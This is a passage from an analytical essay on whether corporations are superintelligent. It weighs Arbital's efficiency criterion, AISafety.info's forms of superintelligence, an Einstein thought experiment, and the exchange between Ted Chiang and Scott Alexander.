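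Arbital offers no measurements for its claim about strategy. Outsiders rarely learn what the smartest employee would have done instead, and they hear more about failed plans than about bad ideas that a committee stopped. The claim is plausible, but establishing it would take a systematic comparison.

Arbital's verdict on self-improvement looks the most dated. Arbital argues that corporate intelligence is almost entirely human, that companies can't improve the basic workings of the brain, and that their cruder attempts to become cleverer tend to produce more bureaucracy. The LessWrong post on organisations had already pointed out that a company can buy computers and pay for AI research. Google now reports that AI generates most of its new code. A company that builds its own AI can improve components that do part of its thinking, and may then use them to build better ones. This weakens Arbital's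 reason for the verdict more than it supports the original argument about corporations, because the improvement would come from better machines, not from organising people.

Arbital also argues that corporations generally can't surprise us in the way a much cleverer mind could. People devise a company's plans, so other people can usually imagine those plans in advance, unless the company's researchers know something that nobody outside does. A rival may fail to guess which market Microsoft will enter next, but it will be able to make sense of the decision. By contrast, a mind with strongly superhuman strategic ability could use tactics no human had ever thought of.

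### Ten thousand average physicists

AISafety.info tests corporations against Bostrom's speed, collective and quality forms of superintelligence, and concludes that they are superintelligent only in a limited, mostly collective sense. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at the same time. The coffee chain is like the firm of tax preparers, because each shop does what it could do alone, while the phone is like the airliner.

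On speed, AISafety.info argues that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second a move. The chess example holds only if a company can't use software. A company or an individual with a chess program on a phone could play superbly at that speed.

In the article's thought experiment about quality, ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, because Einstein "was thinking on a qualitatively higher level". It is hard to see how anyone could run this experiment, so we have to judge it by its assumptions.

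Under the best-idea model, the chance of finding general relativity depends on how unusual an idea it required. Suppose again that the quality of people's ideas averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. If the theory needed an idea of quality 180, ten thousand independent physicists would have about a 27% chance of finding it with one attempt each. If it needed 200, they would have about a 0.3% chance, although a hundred fresh attempts each would raise that to 25%. We don't know what quality of idea the theory needed, or how many different attempts an average physicist could make before repeating herself.

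A lottery of ideas also describes Einstein's work poorly. He developed general relativity between 1907 and 1915, and much of the work was serial, because he needed the results of one step before he could see the next. Thousands of colleagues would not have shortened it much. But his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, helped him with the geometry, so even this famous example of individual genius involved some division of labour.

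The thought experiment also leaves Einstein off the staff. This makes it useful for asking whether a large staff can replace talent, but a real company would try to hire talented people and would then have to recognise their talent. Einstein was working at the Swiss patent office when he began thinking about gravity in 1907, and the office had no use for the idea.

The commenter who thought that clever organisation might produce deeper or faster thought suggests that many people of ordinary intelligence could interact so that together they imitated a greater mind. This is possible in principle if a brain's activity follows rules that people could carry out by hand. Each of the ten thousand physicists would have to simulate 8.6 million neurons. If she needed one second to update each neuron, a round of updates would take about 100 days. If each round represented a thousandth of a second in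 Einstein's brain, the group would need more than 270 years, without sleep, to reproduce one second of his thinking.

Nobody knows the rules in enough detail to try this, and one second is a very generous estimate because a neuron has thousands of connections. Still, the example supports the commenter on depth, because no physicist in the group would have to understand the theory the group produced. It counts against the suggestion about speed, at least for work that must happen in sequence. The experiments in which groups of three solved codes better than the best of three individuals are more practical evidence that cooperation can improve reasoning. But people could solve those puzzles in a single session, so we can't tell from them whether better organisation could replace an Einstein.

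### Would any human pass the efficiency test?

Arbital relies heavily on the two criteria about forecasts and plans, which it combines under the name "efficiency". *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines the term relative to an observer. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. It is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its plans always serve its own goals at least as well as any plan you can think of. If an agent meets both conditions relative to all of humanity, in every domain, Arbital calls it simply "efficient" and considers it almost certainly superintelligent.

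An efficient agent can still make mistakes. Suppose a company's sales forecasts have been wrong by about 10% in each of the last 20 quarters. If they were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with no pattern you could have spotted, the company may still be efficient relative to you. If they were always too high, you can improve the next forecast by subtracting a tenth, even if you know nothing else about the business. Google's internal prediction markets would also have failed this test when they were consistently too optimistic, although they forecast better than the company's experts.

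Arbital's main example of epistemic efficiency is the price of a heavily traded share. If investors could reliably foresee a 10% rise next month, they would buy now and push the price up until no foreseeable rise remained. No similar mechanism corrects a company's plans. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and investors agree that they would be worth $55 under a better chief executive. As long as the board intends to keep the present one, $50 is the right price, and an investor can't change the board's decision by buying a few shares. Arbital observes that a company's share price often rises as soon as it abandons a mistake that many investors had recognised for years.

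That argument is slightly too strong, because an investor rich enough to buy control of the company could replace the chief executive and profit from the change. But takeovers are slow and expensive, so a bad plan can survive long after outsiders have seen what is wrong with it.

A comment under Arbital's article argues that a superintelligence would have to be efficient, because it could foresee and would correct any error in its own estimates that a human could foresee. Companies often fail to correct errors that their own employees may have foreseen. Sales staff, for example, may know that the annual forecast is always too high but leave it alone because the head of sales likes it that way. The article suggests that companies may avoid internal prediction markets partly because the results would embarrass overconfident managers.

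A comment under the AI Impacts article on coordinated human action makes the same case against corporations in almost the same words. It concludes that they are not superintelligences because outsiders can so often see how they could do better. A reply grants that no existing corporation is likely to be efficient compared with the smartest other human institutions, such as markets, which pool the knowledge of many more people. But it adds that a company could be inefficient compared with a market and still be efficient compared with one person.

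A large corporation probably isn't efficient in everything, even relative to one person. But no human would pass that test either. A brilliant physicist who always underestimates how long her papers will take is inefficient relative to any colleague who has noticed. According to Arbital's discussion of chess, programs at the time were already far stronger than any human player, but a human could still sometimes find a better move. The programs therefore failed the efficiency test relative to humanity, even though they exceeded human ability at chess by any ordinary standard.

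The test is especially hard for a large company to pass because so many people are watching. Suppose a thousand well-informed outsiders study each of its major decisions, and each has an independent 1% chance of thinking of a better plan. At least one of them will do so more than 99.99% of the time, so the company would fail relative to humanity on almost every decision. This is a much higher standard than the best-person baseline, because a different person can supply the better plan each time.

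Another commenter on Arbital's article similarly objects that being efficient relative to humans roughly means being "smarter in every way", whereas people who discuss superintelligence usually mean a system that is smarter in some ways. Efficiency would be enough to make a system very important, but it isn't required. A reply defends efficiency as a compact way to separate the superintelligences that matter most from much weaker things such as corporations. The criterion seems reasonable for that purpose, but it can't be used to determine whether corporations exceed human beings, since the ablest human would also fail it.

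That would require following one able person through many decisions. She could have the same information as the board and write down her plan before seeing the company's. If her plans were better on the whole, the company would not exceed human intelligence in strategy on the best-person baseline. Arbital claims that companies are often worse strategists than their own chief executives, which implies that many would fail this test. This claim matters more here than the efficiency test, but Arbital has less evidence for it than for its other claims.

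### Companies as runaway machines

Some writers compare corporations with superintelligent AI to make a point about danger, not ability. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technologists find this believable because their own companies pursue growth regardless of the consequences. He says both the AI and the companies lack "insight", the ability to recognise a pattern in one's own behaviour. The people who run a company may have this ability, but he argues that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

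Chiang considers insight the best test of whether an AI has human-level cognition, and corporations would fail that test. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replies in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* that Facebook "knows" people value friendships away from the screen, since it consists of people who know this, but has no incentive to act on the knowledge. This is a reason to doubt that corporations lack understanding. On a definition like Legg and Hutter's, which measures how well an agent achieves its goals, narrow goals don't make a company less intelligent.

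Alexander mainly objects that Chiang treats a resemblance as evidence about AI. He says astronomers would learn nothing about whether black holes exist from someone calling the Pentagon's budget a black hole. A commenter, komponisto, replies that Chiang was really writing about capitalism. Most of the essay is about that, but Chiang also says that fears of AI reflect technologists' attitudes and needn't correspond to a real threat. Alexander is right that comparing corporations to AI can't support that conclusion. The comparison also can't support the claim that corporations are superhumanly intelligent, because the trait they share with the strawberry-picking AI is single-mindedness, which a stupid agent can have too.
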